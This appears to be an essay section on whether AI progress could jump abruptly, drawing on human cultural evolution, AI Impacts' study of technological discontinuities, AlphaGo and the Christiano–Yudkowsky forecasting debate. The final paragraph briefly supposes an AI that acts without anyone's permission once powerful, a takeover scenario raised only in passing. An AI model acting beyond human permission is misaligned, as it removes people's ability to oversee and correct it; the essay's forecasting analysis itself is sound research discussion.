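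Yudkowsky accepted that about 95% of the relevant improvements should already have been present in the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. This makes human evolution a weaker precedent for a jump. If most of the algorithm was tens of millions of years old and became powerful through later growth, the closest parallel in AI is the transformer, whose advantage grew for years as developers trained larger models.

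### What culture added

Human brains reached roughly their present size about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. The number of neurons can't explain the change since then. An obvious candidate explanation is cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds to it.

Stout and Hecht (2017) describe a disagreement about why only humans have such complex culture. According to "individual cognition" accounts, humans developed richer cultures mainly because individuals became more intelligent. According to other accounts, the main cause was learning from other people. AI Impacts likewise finds it unclear whether humans owe their success to much greater individual intelligence or to group intelligence, which innovations such as language made possible.

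The tools of human foragers suggest that individual intelligence alone doesn't produce advanced technology. *Chimpanzee material culture* calls the technological gap between chimpanzees and foragers "surprisingly narrow", at least for getting food. Foragers have the same brains as engineers, so most of the difference between a digging stick and a tractor comes from accumulated knowledge.

Culture can also turn a small improvement in ability into a large one in results. Ngo cites experiments by Lewis and Laland on how reliably people copy skills. If each person copies a skill correctly with probability p, the average number of attempts until one fails is

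1 / (1 − p)

A skill copied with 90% reliability lasts for 10 attempts on average, compared with 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A species whose members became slightly better at copying each other could therefore keep far more of what they discovered.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that AI training shouldn't produce a jump like the one in human evolution. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, and culture ended that enormous loss. AI developers already train each new model on what people and earlier systems have written, so he thinks most of the gain from inheriting knowledge has already happened.

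Pope's argument is strong for knowledge people have written down, but weaker for what models learn while doing tasks, which they mostly lose when a session ends. If models could reliably pool that experience, they might gain some of the benefit our ancestors got from culture, though judging by current products, the gains would probably come in stages.

Culture also needs an explanation of its own, because chimpanzees learn from each other too but never built up anything comparable. Ngo considers three possibilities:

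- Evolution didn't select for cultural skills directly (45%).
- Such skills aren't very useful below a certain level of general ability (40%).
- Such skills are too complex for a less capable animal to acquire (15%).

He calls these estimates very rough. The 40% case most strongly supports a jump, because culture would suddenly become useful once other skills had reached the right level.

### The search for jumps in technology

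By 2018, AI Impacts had confirmed around five cases in which a single technological advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Katja Grace, who led the research, published the results of a much larger search in 2020. It covered 38 trends, including building height, travel speed and explosive power.

The researchers started mostly with cases that people had suggested as examples of abrupt progress. For each case, they collected the record values of a suitable measure, used judgement to decide whether the earlier trend was linear, exponential or something else, and compared each new record with that trend.

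Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity, counting small and doubtful ones. Twelve had one that equaled more than a century of progress and was clear enough for Grace to call it robust. Ten events caused all of these large jumps, since some affected several trends. Only about 1.4% of new records were jumps of this size.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
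| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | about 2,100 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400, or 11 to 13 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Errors in image recognition | about 3 |

How far the *Great Eastern* was ahead of the trend in ship size depends on the curve used to describe earlier growth. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential curve, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve whose growth rate itself increases.

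### Nuclear weapons

Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives became about three times as powerful per kilogram. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki weighed about 4.7 tonnes and released as much energy as 21,000 tonnes of TNT, or about 4,500 times its own weight in TNT. At the earlier exponential rate, an improvement that large would have taken about 7,000 years.

The jump was so large because splitting an atomic nucleus releases millions of times more energy than rearranging chemical bonds, and explosives have nothing in between. A chain reaction also has a sharp threshold. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, a starting number N becomes

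N × k^n

after n generations. Starting from a million neutrons, k = 0.999 leaves about 45 after 10,000 generations, while k = 1.001 gives about 22 billion. Yudkowsky uses this to show how a tiny improvement can change the outcome completely. He thinks AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold.

Alexander doubts that the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction works for AI, because nothing in AI research corresponds to losing neutrons. Any system that can keep improving itself is above the threshold in some sense, but each improvement may take years. Christiano expects AI to speed up research a little, then a lot, before it can do all the research alone.

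Even nuclear weapons did not jump on every important measure. Grace's group found no clear evidence that the first bombs were a cheaper way to produce explosions. Christiano estimated that it took a few more years and tens of billions of dollars before nuclear weapons provided significantly more destruction or deterrence per dollar. Scientists discovered fission, the decisive idea, in December 1938, but building a bomb from it took more than six years and a vast government project.

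### A new material and a new learning method

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only at very low temperatures. The record rose from 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 23 in 1973. In 1986 two IBM researchers in Zurich found a ceramic that worked at about 35, and within a year another team had one that worked at 93. The earlier trend, including the 1986 result, was about 0.41 degrees a year, so the 1987 jump was

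(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

The discovery of ceramic superconductors is a better precedent for a missing algorithm than the bomb is. A small team found something that established theory had not predicted, and a simple recipe gave a large improvement almost immediately. But the first discovery was 26 years ahead of the trend, and a different team made the larger jump. The ceramics were also brittle and hard to make into wire, so the sudden record on one measure did not bring an equally sudden improvement in practical uses, and most hospital MRI scanners still use an older metal alloy.

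AlexNet is a closer case still, because it was a learning system. This neural network won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs had to identify the objects in photographs, and its success persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning. The best error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet cut it to 16.4%, which gives a discontinuity of

(25.8 − 16.4) / 2.4 − 1 ≈ 3 years

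The trend rests on only two earlier results, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, the switch to neural networks, the most important change of method in modern AI, was well short of a ten-year jump on the measure that made it famous. This also bears on Ngo's worry about neglected ideas, because many researchers had overlooked neural networks for decades, yet the method was only a few years ahead on this measure when it finally won.

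### Whether a new algorithm would resemble these cases

New physical principles helped cause several of the ten largest jumps, but others came mainly from building something much bigger. The *Great Eastern* was an enormous version of an existing kind of ship, and the George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record for the longest bridge span. Someone could produce a jump in AI the same way by suddenly spending far more than anyone else, but that is harder now that several companies already spend as much as they can on computing power.

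Crossing a threshold can also cause a sudden jump. Aircraft had been faster than ships for years, but the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped only in 1919, when an aircraft could first carry enough fuel to cross nonstop. A better learning algorithm could cause a similar jump in AI's performance at jobs where poor learning was the only thing holding it back.

Nothing came between chemical explosives and nuclear weapons in energy density, and this seems to be the feature of nuclear weapons that a learning algorithm is least likely to share. Adding more TNT never gives it the energy density of uranium, but developers can often make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The jump view requires an algorithm whose abilities existing methods can't match at any affordable scale. Byrnes believes that the brain uses such an algorithm, but the changes of method in AI so far give little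 reason to expect one.

### What the base rate can tell us

Grace's team looked for examples of abrupt progress, so the 32% of trends with a large jump is probably too high for technology in general. Poor records can also add false jumps, because a missing intermediate invention makes the next one look like a bigger advance. Other features of the study make abrupt progress look rarer. A trend that covers several centuries contains many uneventful years, and the study leaves out the first instance of a new kind of thing, which is where some people expect general AI to have its effect.

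Ngo has a more basic objection to applying the record to AI. People design the parts of most technologies, but in machine learning an automatic training process does most of the design, using computation that gets cheaper every year. If a new idea multiplies the value of computation, finding it late will cause a larger jump than finding it early, but if ideas and computation can replace each other, steady growth in computation will smooth out the jumps. Ngo suspects that AI has moved towards the case where ideas multiply the value of computation, so he would compare it with fields such as DNA sequencing, where an important resource also got exponentially cheaper.

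This is a good reason to give AI's own record more weight than bridges and ships. AI Impacts found that chess programs jumped ahead by a little over five years' worth of progress in 2007. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the transformer was worth about two years of algorithmic progress, though other calculations give more. AI Impacts also said it would take the possibility of a discontinuity in AI more seriously if recent progress included a substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had been working to improve. OpenAI's o3 result on ARC-AGI-1 meets that condition only if it is compared with earlier language models alone.

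### The dispute over AlphaGo

AlphaGo is the hardest recent case to classify. DeepMind's program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, earlier than many experts expected. Yudkowsky cited it in the 2021 exchange as evidence that AI breaks trends. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the jump and tried to measure it.

Christiano first measured in "stones", a unit of playing strength in Go, and put DeepMind's later, stronger version five or six years ahead of the trend. He then used Elo ratings, which predict how often one player beats another. Go programs had been gaining roughly 200 points a year, and the new program was about 3,200 points stronger than the best one of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten years. Ten years is on the edge of what AI Impacts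 counts as a substantial discontinuity, and his first estimate was well below that threshold.

Yudkowsky objected that after a surprising event, somebody can nearly always find a measure that makes it look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph of earlier progress in Go dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. That is a fair defence of the trend line, but it doesn't show that people used the line to predict a victory in 2016. Yudkowsky recalled that skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance of winning the match, and he had not disagreed.

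Christiano attributed the jump in Go to a lack of earlier investment. Individuals and small teams had written most Go programs, so a large laboratory could move far ahead at once. He expected fewer such surprises in fields where companies already spend billions. Yudkowsky replied that important inventions often come from a neglected part of a large field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did. He argued that total spending on AI would not prevent a jump if almost none of it went to the right idea.

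### Predictions made in advance

A measure that changes smoothly is good evidence for Christiano's view only if he named it beforehand. Similarly, Yudkowsky can count a surprise as a success only if his view made it more likely. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including income from programming assistants and test scores. Yudkowsky found it hard to choose a bet because he expected many trends to continue normally until shortly before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

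Christiano made a clear forecast that AI coding assistants would start out poor, improve gradually, and greatly speed up coding before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. The growth of METR's time horizon over many model releases fits his forecast well. Yudkowsky said he would not have been surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap in two years, so this growth is weak evidence for or against his view.

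Yudkowsky predicted that AI would pass through the range of human ability faster and faster in one field after another. The rise from under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in eight months fits this prediction. However, Christiano also expected such transitions to take years rather than the decades they took in chess and Go, so the two forecasts differ less than they seem to.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found that they disagreed about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard by solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had considered their views equally likely should now favour Yudkowsky's by at least two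 to one, on this result alone.

The result is stronger evidence for fast progress than for a jump. In 2024 a DeepMind system had solved four of the six problems and finished one point below gold, so a slightly weaker system preceded this one. Both men had also thought the event unlikely.

Christiano's forecast about world output could provide a much larger test. But Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep many capable systems out of the economy, so output could grow normally until an AI no longer needed anyone's permission to act. He and Christiano both recognized that, in that case, Yudkowsky could be proved right only when it was too late to collect on a bet.
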